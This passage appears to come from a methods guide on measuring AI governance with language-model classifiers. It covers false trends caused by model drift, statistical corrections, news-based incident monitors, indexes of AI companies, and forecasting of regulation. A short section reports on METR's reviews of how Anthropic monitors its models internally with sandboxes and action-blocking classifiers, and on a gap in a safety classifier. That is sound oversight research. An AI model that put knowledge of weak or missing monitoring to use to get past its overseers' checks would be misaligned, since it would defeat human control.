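The chart shows calls for outside assessment growing by about 60%, although only the model has changed. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 93.8%, and few teams would reject a classifier over that drop. A significance test wouldn't reveal the error. With 10,000 documents per season, the usual 95% interval is only about half a percentage point either side of each figure, so the rise would look statistically significant. Collecting more documents would narrow the intervals without correcting the error.

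For a category this rare, a change in recall affects the observed share much less than an equal change in the false positive rate. If recall had dropped from 90% to 70% and nothing else had changed, the observed share would have fallen only from 6.4% to 5.4%.

Switching models can create a false trend. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tested whether models would flag any of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written, when none were. Given the same prompt and ten reviews at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 13 days later, flagged 13%. Both flagged none when they received the reviews one by one. A team that processed reviews in batches and switched to the second model would have reported a fourfold rise in AI-written reviews.

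If the analyst knows the error rates, she can turn the formula around:

True share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This gives (0.064 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 5.0% for spring and (0.102 − 0.06) / 0.84 = 5.0% for autumn, so the trend disappears. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. The estimator works only with error rates from the same period as the figure being corrected. An analyst who applied the spring rates to the autumn figure would get 9.3% and still report a large rise.

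Classification errors that stay stable over time distort a trend little. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used a model to trace the uses of the verb "consider" over ten decades. In one of its two tasks, the model's 14 errors in the checked sample were spread across the period and shifted proportions by at most 0.11 percentage points. *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature* (2025), which sorted species names by origin, found that yearly trends from model labels closely followed those from human labels in every category except "Other". That exception is a concern for monitors, which need "Other" to catch new developments.

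### Models that change under the same name

A team may not know that its model has changed. Providers let users call a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4o", or by a dated version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns that the general name may point to a new model at any time, and recommends calling the dated version and recording it with every run.

Dated versions are safer but not perfectly stable. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. OpenAI's dated GPT-4.1 received identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, and its preference for founders from elite universities was about a fifth smaller the second time. Facchini calls this version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers a model, for example through safety filters or default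 settings, while the name still refers to the same model. The evidence has a gap because the 2025 run did not log which model answered.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift over a much shorter period. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same moral dilemmas in June and August, using a model name that Anthropic documents as a fixed version. The effect of answer order roughly halved, while another measure of bias stayed the same to three decimal places. The model also began refusing two questions. A team that checked only the unchanged measure would have concluded that the model was stable, and if a monitor dropped documents the model refused to classify, their loss would have gone unnoticed.

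Providers can also retire or replace models. A year after Facchini tested four models in 2025, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service he used to access it. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini calls such replacements and retirements product drift, and found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice. A team can avoid this drift by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it.

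### "LLM hacking"

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) measures how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions in practice. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Comparing texts from two periods is the same kind of test. The researchers ran every test twice, with human labels and with a model's labels. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

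| Model | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | Found a false difference | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so it gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. It falls as models grow, but nearly all of the improvement comes from missing or reversing fewer real differences. The rate of false differences is about the same for the smallest and largest Llama models, and is five times the 5% that a significance test should allow. A larger model would therefore help a monitor notice real trends but would do little to prevent false ones.

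On one task, a model and prompt with a high F1 score of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of leading to a wrong conclusion. Even when models correctly found a difference, their estimates of its size were off by 41% on average for GPT-4o and by more for most other models.

The style of the prompt (whether it was detailed or contained examples) explained almost none of the variation in average risk, and the choice of model explained little beyond its effect on accuracy. But for a particular hypothesis, the combination of model and prompt could determine the result. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference 94% of the time, or 70% with only the seven best models. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest trend can therefore find a trend almost anywhere, even without meaning to mislead.

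The 31% is probably too high for a current monitor. The newest models in the study came out in spring 2025, and the scoring was strict near the significance threshold. If human labels gave a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels gave 0.04, that counted as an error. Baumann and colleagues found their results largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human labels. However, they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and policy documents contain many such passages.

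### Replies from 2026

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* proposes that researchers publish their prompt and analysis plan, then run them on the next suitable model released, so that they can't tune the prompt to the model. Across 20 models, 23 combinations of model and prompt set-up produced a false finding about the 2020 reviews, and 17 of them no longer did so with the next model. On a second task, comparing food diaries, 32 of 44 such combinations no longer produced a false finding. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

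Only three flagged reviews in 100 were needed to count as a false finding, so some of the 17 may have been flukes that would have vanished anyway. The five models released between mid-April and late May 2026 never flagged that many, which suggests that newer models make fewer of these errors. But a model that always answered "human" would also have stayed below the threshold.

This remedy is a problem for ongoing monitoring, because switching to a new model breaks the time series. It suits a single finding, such as "calls for outside assessment doubled this year", which a team can confirm by having the next model recode both years.

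*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that ordinary standard errors can make confidence intervals too narrow. When models rated the safety of 141 AI responses, the choice of rating model accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. Ordinary standard errors leave out both sources of uncertainty. In two applications they were 53 to 70% too small, and the shortfall grows with the number of documents.

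Models can also create false patterns. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that models labelling online conversations produced a false rule that addressing someone as "you" leads to escalation. An AI governance monitor could make the same kind of error with a word such as "audit", so that growing use of the word would look like growth in auditing.

### Correcting the count with expert coding

Experts can't code 10,000 documents, but they can code 200 drawn at random and show how far off the model is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method that makes no assumptions about how the model errs. For a simple share, the estimate is:

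Estimate = experts' share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the archive − model's share in the sample)

With λ = 1, the method uses the model's labels in full and corrects for their measured bias. Suppose that in autumn the model flags 10.2% of the archive and 20 of the 200 sampled documents, while the experts find only 10 of the sampled documents relevant. The estimate is 5% + (10.2% − 10%) = 5.2%. With λ = 0, the estimate comes from the experts' sample alone. A value in between gives less weight to a poor model, and software can set it to make the interval as narrow as possible. The Python package ppi_py does the calculation, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

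*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami et al., 2023) extends the idea to regressions, such as one testing whether a topic grew faster in one country than another. Its method, design-based supervised learning, starts with a predicted label for every document. If an expert also coded the document, the method adds the expert's label minus the predicted one, divided by the document's chance of being sampled for expert coding. If that chance was 1 in 50, dividing by it multiplies the difference by 50, so that it also represents 49 documents that no expert coded.

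The value of the model depends on how good it is. These are approximate 95% margins for the earlier example, with a true share of 5% and 200 expert-coded documents:

| Method | Spring model (2% false positives) | Autumn model (6% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' sample alone | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| Inverted error formula | ±2.4 | ±4.0 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±2.1 | ±3.4 |
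| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±1.9 | ±2.4 |

With the autumn model, two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the model, because it makes more mistakes than there are relevant documents. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 1,800 expert-coded documents without a model, 1,200 with the autumn model and 700 with the spring model. At ten minutes per document, the spring model would save each coder over 180 hours, but each would still have almost 120 hours of coding to do.

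Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies of this kind. Without correction, model labels produced false differences in 30 to 38% of cases, even when the researchers mixed in some human labels. Confidence-driven inference, which is related to the methods above, has experts label the documents the model is most likely to get wrong. With 100 human labels, it lowered the rate of false differences to about 5%. But corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk of error, about 20%. Choosing the model that did best on a human-coded sample, instead of defaulting to GPT-4o, lowered the risk by only about 4 percentage points. Model labels were mainly useful when there were very few human labels.

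### When the correction fails

The most likely mistake in a monitor is to draw one expert sample for the whole period. In the example, the model overstates the share by 1.4 points in spring and 5.2 in autumn. A pooled sample would show an average error of 3.3 points, and subtracting that from both seasons would give 3.1% and 6.9%. These estimates would be closer to the truth on average, but the false rise of 3.8 points would remain. Each period needs its own sample, which means 400 documents to compare two seasons. Even then, the margin on the difference is about ±3 points, so a real rise from 5% to 7% could easily go unnoticed.

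Egami and colleagues note that their method assumes an archive that is complete from the start, whereas a monitor's archive grows every week. The inverted formula has a similar weakness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct GPT-5.4's judgments on 65,704 pairs of review comments, and had to assume that error rates from 164 expert-labelled pairs held for all of them. GPT-5.4 made three false positives among 94 pairs, so its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. That uncertainty would obscure the size of a category with a true share of 5%.

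The formula also becomes unstable when recall is only slightly higher than the false positive rate, because it then divides by a number close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). It is useless when the model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model meant to catch errors by AI agents handling transactions caught about a fifth of them. On one set the model reported no errors, which gave no indication of how many there were. Likewise, a monitor's report of zero examples of a new practice doesn't show how common the practice is until someone has measured the monitor's recall.

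Every correction assumes the expert labels are right, so experts need to label the sample independently and without seeing the model's labels, as sound validation also requires. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), experts who saw a model's suggestions accepted them up to 92% of the time, depending on the question. If that happened in the correction sample, the model's measured error would shrink and the correction would remove too little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a method that sometimes works without expert labels but relies more on assumptions about how the model errs.

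### Running a monitor over several years

Before the first run, the team should write down the dated model version, the prompt, the settings, the number of documents per request and the rule for refused or unreadable answers. The number of documents per request matters because it made the difference between 0% and 13% in the peer-review test. The plan should also name a replacement model, since the original may be withdrawn without notice.

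To detect drift, the team can then relabel a fixed set of about 1,000 old documents every month and compare the labels. In the worked example, the number of flags would jump from 64 to 102. Some labels will change even without drift. When *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* repeated identical prompts within four weeks, two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. With a model like Luna, the direction of the changes is more informative than their number, because random changes should add and remove flags about equally if the true rates are stable.

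When the model changes, the new one should recode the entire archive. In the example, this would put both spring and autumn at 10.2%, correctly showing no change, though the level would still be wrong. The old and new models should also both code at least one common period, so that readers can see how much of any jump came from the switch. Recoding doesn't help if the documents have changed in a way that confuses the model, as with the renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence", and only expert coding of recent documents will reveal that.

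The published figure should have an interval that reflects both the expert sample's uncertainty and the spread between models. In Messing's test, using three models and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by about half but took nine times as many model calls. A fair report on the example would give the share as 5% in both seasons, plus or minus 2 points, with no detectable change.

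Few teams can have experts code 200 documents per period for every chart, though the same random sample can serve all the categories. A quicker check is to read 50 flagged documents from each period whenever a rise appears, which takes one person about 17 hours. In spring about 35 of the 50 would be relevant, and in autumn about 22. Multiplying each observed share by its precision gives 4.5% in both periods, so the apparent rise disappears. The check assumes that recall stayed the same, so it can expose a false rise more reliably than a false decline.

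## Following incidents and companies through news and company documents

The corrections for classifier errors can recover the right count of documents, but the documents may still misrepresent the world. Newspapers report some harms and miss others, and companies choose what to publish. Expert coding doesn't fix this, because the experts read the same articles and filings as the model. The mostly American archive behind the MIT scores had the same problem, but it is more serious for news and company documents.

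### How the OECD turns news into incidents

The OECD launched its AI Incidents Monitor at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2023. The monitor counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. An event that could plausibly have led to an incident counts as a hazard.

The articles come through Event Registry, a news-monitoring service. The OECD says the monitor draws on 150,000 news sources worldwide and more than a million stories a day. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the service groups articles that cover the same news into one "event", so a crash that 300 newspapers report should count once.

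Language models then do the sorting. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as it stood in September 2025, describes these steps:

1. The monitor retrieves events that carry an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
2. GPT-4o mini reads each event's summary and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards.
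3. GPT-4o classifies the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
4. The same two models sort the individual articles in the same way.

The larger model receives only what the smaller one keeps, so it can remove false positives but can't recover incidents the smaller one discarded. Tagging can miss incidents even earlier. If a welfare agency's software wrongly demands repayments and reporters call it "a computer error", the event may never get an AI tag. A summary can also leave out the AI system if the article doesn't mention it until the ninth paragraph.

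Language matters for the same reason. "Worldwide" describes where the outlets are, but an event needs a correct tag and a good summary before either model reads it. A tagger that works less well in Vietnamese than in English would make Vietnam look safer, even if GPT-4o read both languages perfectly. A table of incidents by the language of the first report would be an easy way to look for this.

The OECD also describes a separate method for events before November 2024. A chart that spans that month may therefore combine two ways of counting, which could create a false trend, just as a change of model could.

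In *Steering AI's Future*, an OECD paper, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) acknowledge that the monitor relies solely on media reports and that its information is most likely incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. The OECD planned to let people submit reports and to add court rulings and decisions by oversight bodies. Those sources would help because they don't depend on an editor's interest in the story.

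### Using the AI Incident Database as a check

The AI Incident Database relies on people to find incidents. Sean McGregor started it with sponsorship from the nonprofit Partnership on AI and modelled it on aviation incident reporting, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Anyone can submit a report, which editors review before publication, but the material still comes mainly from news and trade media.

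*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the two collections and warns researchers to consider how each one is built before using it for counts.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| How events enter | Models filter news events | People submit reports, editors review them |
| Harm that nearly happened | Can count as a hazard | Counts as an incident |
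| Incidents | 9,218 | 1,460 |
| Hazards | 5,312 | No separate category |

The OECD's collection is six times as large as the database if you count only incidents, and ten times as large if you include hazards. Neither figure shows which collection is closer to the true number of harms. The OECD's monitor may be finding incidents that nobody submits to the database, or it may be counting stories that an editor would reject.

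The database's growth is also hard to interpret, even with human review. It held 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), so it more than doubled in the following two years or so. Harm may have increased, more people may have learned about the database, or editors may have worked through a backlog.

The database is still useful as a partial answer key for the monitor. An analyst could draw 200 of its incidents at random, leave out the near misses, and search for each one in the OECD's collection. Suppose she finds 60% of them. That is an estimate of the monitor's recall, and it also gives a rough total:

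Estimated total = incidents in the monitor / share of the database's incidents that the monitor also has

If all 9,218 incidents are genuine, the estimated total is about 15,400. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that the two collections are independent, but a famous incident will probably be in both, and one that no newspaper covered will probably be in neither. The true recall would therefore be below 60% and the true total above 15,400. At five minutes per search, the check would take about 17 hours. A separate sample of the monitor's incidents would show how many are genuine.

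The two collections may become less independent. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses a language model to classify incidents, so that the database can handle more reports and recode old ones when its categories change. If both collections use models to assign categories, agreement between them on a figure such as the share of incidents involving children will be weaker evidence that the figure is right.

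### When coverage rises faster than harm

The number of incidents in a news-based monitor depends on three things:

Recorded incidents = harms × share that the press reports × share of those that the monitor catches

Suppose AI systems cause 2,000 harms of a certain kind every year, the press reports 5% of them, and the monitor detects 80% of those. It records 80 incidents. The next year, newspapers assign more reporters to AI and cover 10% of the harms. The monitor now records 160 incidents, so harm appears to have doubled. The corrections from the previous section would not remove this rise, because they adjust only for the monitor's detection rate, which is still 80%.

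Press attention can grow for reasons that have little to do with harm. After one shocking case, reporters look for similar ones, and editors may describe as "an AI failure" something they would have called a software glitch five years earlier. Lawsuits can also distort the count and the dates. A death, the family's lawsuit a year later and the eventual ruling are separate pieces of news, so one harm could appear as three events, the last two dated by the legal case rather than the death.

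The usual remedy is to divide the number of reported incidents by total coverage of AI. If the press covered 40,000 AI events in the first year and 80,000 in the second, incidents were 0.2% of the total in both years, and the apparent rise disappears. The same calculation can also hide a real rise in incidents.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if reporting doubled | Year 2, if harm doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
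| Harms | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Incidents in the monitor | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| All AI events in the news | 40,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Incidents as a share of AI events | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the last column, product launches doubled general AI news, while harm doubled independently. The monitor's figures are identical in both versions of year 2. Telling them apart requires a source that doesn't depend on press interest, such as accident reports that companies must file with a regulator. If those reports stay flat while the monitor's count doubles, more press attention is the likelier explanation. Even a real doubling of harm might mean only that twice as many people were using AI, a distinction that matters to a regulator deciding whether the technology has become more dangerous.

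The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and classifies each theme's share of the coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. Using shares adjusts for the general growth in AI news, but a theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises. If reports about cyberattacks rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 2,000, their share would fall from 10% to 7.5%. The paper describes its results as proportional coverage, but a headline about "declining" risks might not make that clear. Newspapers also favour novelty, so a type of fraud may fade from the news because it has become common.

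Asking a language model which harms to look for introduces another bias. In their 2024 paper *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos trained GPT-3 and the small open model Mistral-7B on AI impacts described in news articles. They compared the impacts these models generated with those from GPT-4 and a version of Mistral-7B trained only to follow general instructions. The news-trained Mistral's suggestions were about as good as GPT-4's, but the instruction-following models left gaps in some categories of impact that the news-trained models covered.

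Those models are old and current ones may have different gaps, but the comparison is easy to repeat. A team that lets a model write the categories for an incident monitor may never count the harms that the model left out. A list drawn only from the news leaves out harms that reporters haven't noticed. It makes sense to use both and then have groups that work with those affected, such as trade unions or patient groups, add what is missing.

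### Coding the governance of two agent standards

Companies and standards bodies also leave public records, and some are detailed enough to show who argued for what. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure*, used language models to study two standards that let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) find and communicate with one another. Google launched one, A2A, in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. A steering committee with one seat for each of eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, votes on contested changes. The other, ERC-8004, is a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can join its discussion, and it advances by rough consensus without formal votes.

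Wang and Zhang collected 6,030 records from public forums and code repositories. After they removed bot messages and texts of under 20 characters, 4,323 remained, of which 4,181 were about A2A and only 142 about ERC-8004. A Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.5, gave each record four labels:

- the author's institution, such as Google, MetaMask or independent
- the type of argument (technical, governance principle, economic, process or off-topic)
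- the stance (support, oppose, modify, neutral or off-topic)
- whether the proposal was adopted, rejected or pending

The pair then grouped the records into themes and mapped which participants talked to and agreed with each other. Technical arguments made up 74% of the ERC-8004 records and 62% of the A2A records, while process arguments made up 14% and 25%. Trust and security was the theme of 34.5% of the ERC-8004 records but only 4% of the A2A records, which as a whole were spread over documentation, software tools and other engineering work. Participation was very unequal in both discussions.

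People checked only the institution labels, looking up the 109 most active contributors and changing the affiliation of 40. For the other labels, Wang and Zhang compared four models with each other and found moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure for more than two coders) between 0.48 and 0.58. The Moonshot model agreed almost perfectly with its own earlier answers, but this shows only that it was consistent. Because people didn't code a sample, the study can't show whether the models were right about what counts as a process argument.

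Wang and Zhang's more instructive check was a full rerun, in which they added 33 related Ethereum proposals, relabelled everything with three other models, and had one of those models write a new list of themes.

| | ERC, first run | ERC, rerun | A2A, first run | A2A, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records on the Ethereum side, or for A2A | 142 | 1,664 | 4,181 | about 4,060 |
| Largest theme | Trust and security, 34.5% | Compliance, 31.1% | Documentation, 10.8% | Documentation, 31.4% |
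| Participants in the largest connected group | 33% | 92% | 53% | 29% |
| Density of agreement between participants | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Some findings were the same in both runs. Technical arguments still dominated, A2A still had about twice the share of process arguments, and participants in the Ethereum discussions still agreed with each other more. But the share of A2A records about documentation tripled, with no change in the records themselves. The new list had 12 themes instead of 19, so each theme covered more. Someone who treated the two runs as two different years would have reported a surge of interest in documentation.

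The connectivity result reversed in the rerun. According to the paper's abstract, the two communities are about equally fragmented, but in the rerun the Ethereum network was almost fully connected and the A2A network was more fragmented. Wang and Zhang suggest that open governance keeps deliberation on the public record, while corporate governance moves important conversations to calls and private forums. That may well be true, but it can't explain why the A2A figure fell from 53% to 29% between two analyses of the same records. Who posted in which thread doesn't depend on a model's labels, so the filtering or the way the network was built had probably changed too.

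Wang and Zhang write that the comparison isolates the effect of the form of governance, but the A2A records come from a working code repository, while most of the original ERC-8004 records come from a single forum thread. A code repository will contain a lot of discussion about documentation, whoever runs it. It would be fairer to compare the forum thread with only A2A's discussions of its specification.

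Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the public record excludes the steering committee's meetings, Google's internal design reviews and negotiations with partners. Even a model that labelled all 4,181 A2A records perfectly would therefore miss many of the conversations that determined the standard's content.

### Two indexes of AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on what they disclose about their data, their models and how the models are used. For the 2025 edition, the researchers used AI agents to help gather the evidence. Agents suit this task because a developer's disclosures may be scattered over hundreds of pages, which are tedious for a person to search. An agent's omissions are harder to check than its finds, because a person would have to repeat the search to learn whether the company disclosed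 nothing or the agent missed the page.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and covered companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time, which may explain part of the fall.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses human graders, and its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew, such as risk assessment or governance, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

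Unlike a yes-or-no indicator, experts can weigh a company's promises against its behaviour. The panel did this when it marked down companies that had weakened earlier pledges to pause development. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed, as they could if two coders had applied a codebook.

The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five in the ranking. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be about 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. Answering also helps a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and because the survey asks about matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing policies. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, the highest-ranked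 company that didn't answer, scored 0.87, so the survey could easily have decided fifth place.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, fell from fourth to seventh in the same edition in which it skipped the survey for the first time. The index says that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. That could mean that xAI has no such team or that it has published nothing about one. The Future of Life Institute admits that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

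Public documents are the right evidence for the transparency index, which measures disclosure, but they are only indirect evidence of the conduct that the safety index tries to measure.

### What the public version left out

The public version of Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, was redacted but still long and detailed, with an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. The headings cover automated monitoring and tests of that monitoring, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) and classifiers that block actions. A language model using the MIT project's rubric would very likely have given the report the top score.

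METR's review of the internal version, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), found that examples missing from the public version made the monitoring look weaker than public evidence suggested. It still concluded that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards. Someone with only the public text could have reached the same conclusion about risk for the wrong reason, which would matter once the models improved.

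This is one case, and the review was light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which gave them a fuller description of the monitoring, but they did not test it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much wider access for its later assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that risk had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic did redact evidence that time, and told METR it did so to avoid helping other developers.

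A company may also be wrong about its own conduct. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to limit chemical and biological risks. Anything it published about that safeguard during those months could have been sincere but inaccurate. A tool that reads only public text may also wrongly score a company as doing nothing to protect its model weights, because a company that protects them well has good reasons not to explain how.

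Financial filings have similar limits. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It counts an incident as covered if the company's filing mentions that type of risk, even if the filing doesn't describe the incident. An incident missing from a filing may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have kept the cost quiet. The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

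Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that readers can judge it. Publishing this evidence would help automated monitoring more than better models would. A classifier can extract almost no information from a sentence such as "we monitor internal use", but it can compare a published detection rate with next year's.

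### Checks that help

A monitor needs to log the outlets, queries, languages and dates of its searches, and any pages that failed to load. It can then report "searched and found nothing" separately from "not searched". A company index would need a third value, "not searched", beside "disclosed" and "not disclosed". A second agent or a person could repeat the searches behind a random sample of the "not disclosed" entries, where the agent's mistakes are hardest to see.

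To test coverage across languages, a team can have speakers of Korean and Portuguese, for example, search one month of local press for AI incidents without looking at the monitor's results. If they find 40 incidents and the monitor has 10 of them, its recall for those languages is about 25%, and a map of incidents by country based on its data would be badly misleading. Searching with translations of the monitor's English queries is a weaker test, because local reporters may use different words for the same systems.

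Incident counts over time should come from a fixed list of outlets, since adding sources will turn up more incidents even if nothing else changes. The chart can show the number of incidents next to the total number of AI events from the same outlets. If both rise together, the counts don't show whether harm is increasing, and the text beside the chart should include this caveat.

The monitor should record whether the company itself, an outside reviewer with access, or a court or regulator vouches for each claim about conduct. If it has only the company's account, it should write "the company reports that it monitors internal use" rather than "the company monitors internal use." The entry for Anthropic in autumn 2026 would include both the company's detailed description and the judgment of reviewers who saw the internal version and thought the monitoring was weaker.

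## Spotting new regulation before it arrives

Companies and governments want to know what a regulator will do next, as well as how many laws and incidents there have already been. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Application for Regulatory Horizon Scanning*, concluded that language models can "reliably forecast" the content of final guidance. They tested this on a UK rule against greenwashing, which means making misleading claims about how sustainable a product is.

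### Forecasting the anti-greenwashing guidance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, requires their claims about environmental or social benefits to be fair, clear and not misleading. It consulted on guidance for the rule from November 28, 2023 to January 26, 2024 and published the final version in April. The rule took effect on May 31. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Strathclyde, worked in four stages:

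1. **Exploration.** Automated Google and LinkedIn searches collected 10,471 news articles, consultation responses, blog posts and transcripts. Filters then removed duplicates and comments that were vague or off the subject.
2. **Assessment.** GPT-4o summarised the concerns of firms and investors, such as unclear scope, the risk of lawsuits and a tight timetable.
3. **Application.** GPT-4o forecast the content of the final guidance, and the team measured how similar the forecast was to the real text.
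4. **Continuation.** The team planned to refine the process and repeat it.

Zhang and colleagues say they conducted the study during the consultation. They may well have collected the documents then, but GPT-4o must have made its forecast after the FCA published the final guidance, because OpenAI did not release the model until May 2024.

A forecast made after the event can still be a fair test if the model hasn't seen the outcome. GPT-4o may not have learned the guidance in training, since the smaller GPT-4o mini has a training cutoff of October 1, 2023, but the paper doesn't give GPT-4o's version or cutoff. The filters are a bigger concern. They applied four standards, including that content must be clear and capable of being substantiated, and a footnote in the paper cites the FCA's final guidance as their source. The filters may therefore have selected evidence using the guidance the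 model was meant to predict.

The consultation draft may have contained the same standards, which would make the filters harmless. But it would also make the forecast easier, because a program that copied the draft would probably have scored well. When data collection began, the FCA had already proposed guidance with examples and a start date, and the only open question was what the FCA would change. The forecast therefore needed to be more accurate than the draft, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

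### What the similarity scores measure

Zhang and colleagues used five methods to compare texts. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, measures how much their words overlap. The most advanced, BERT and RoBERTa, are language models that compare meaning. RoBERTa had an accuracy of 0.87, BERT 0.86 and Jaccard 0.62. Zhang and colleagues treat the high figures as evidence that the forecast was good.

However, the paper also describes evaluating the similarity methods with customised language models. That would mean the 0.87 shows that RoBERTa usually agreed with another model about which texts were similar, which is little evidence that the forecast was accurate. The paper prints neither the forecast nor the prompt, so readers can't check. Any two documents about greenwashing in UK finance would also be fairly similar.

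A more useful comparison, made with a language model's help, checks eight concerns from investment institutions against the final guidance. It marks three concerns as addressed, three as partly addressed and two as largely unmet, including a request for legal protection for firms that rely on other people's data. Two of the three "addressed" concerns were about timing, and the paper credits the FCA with phased deadlines. But those deadlines mostly belong to a separate disclosure and labelling regime, and the anti-greenwashing rule took effect on the date the FCA had proposed. The FCA therefore clearly met only one of the three, a request for less detailed communication with professional clients.

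GPT-4o seems to have summarised consultation responses usefully. These responses are good evidence of what firms want, but much weaker evidence of what a regulator will do.

### Hindsight leakage

Hindsight leakage can greatly improve a score even when the model has only a faint memory of the outcome. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a forecast pulled part of the way towards the answer:

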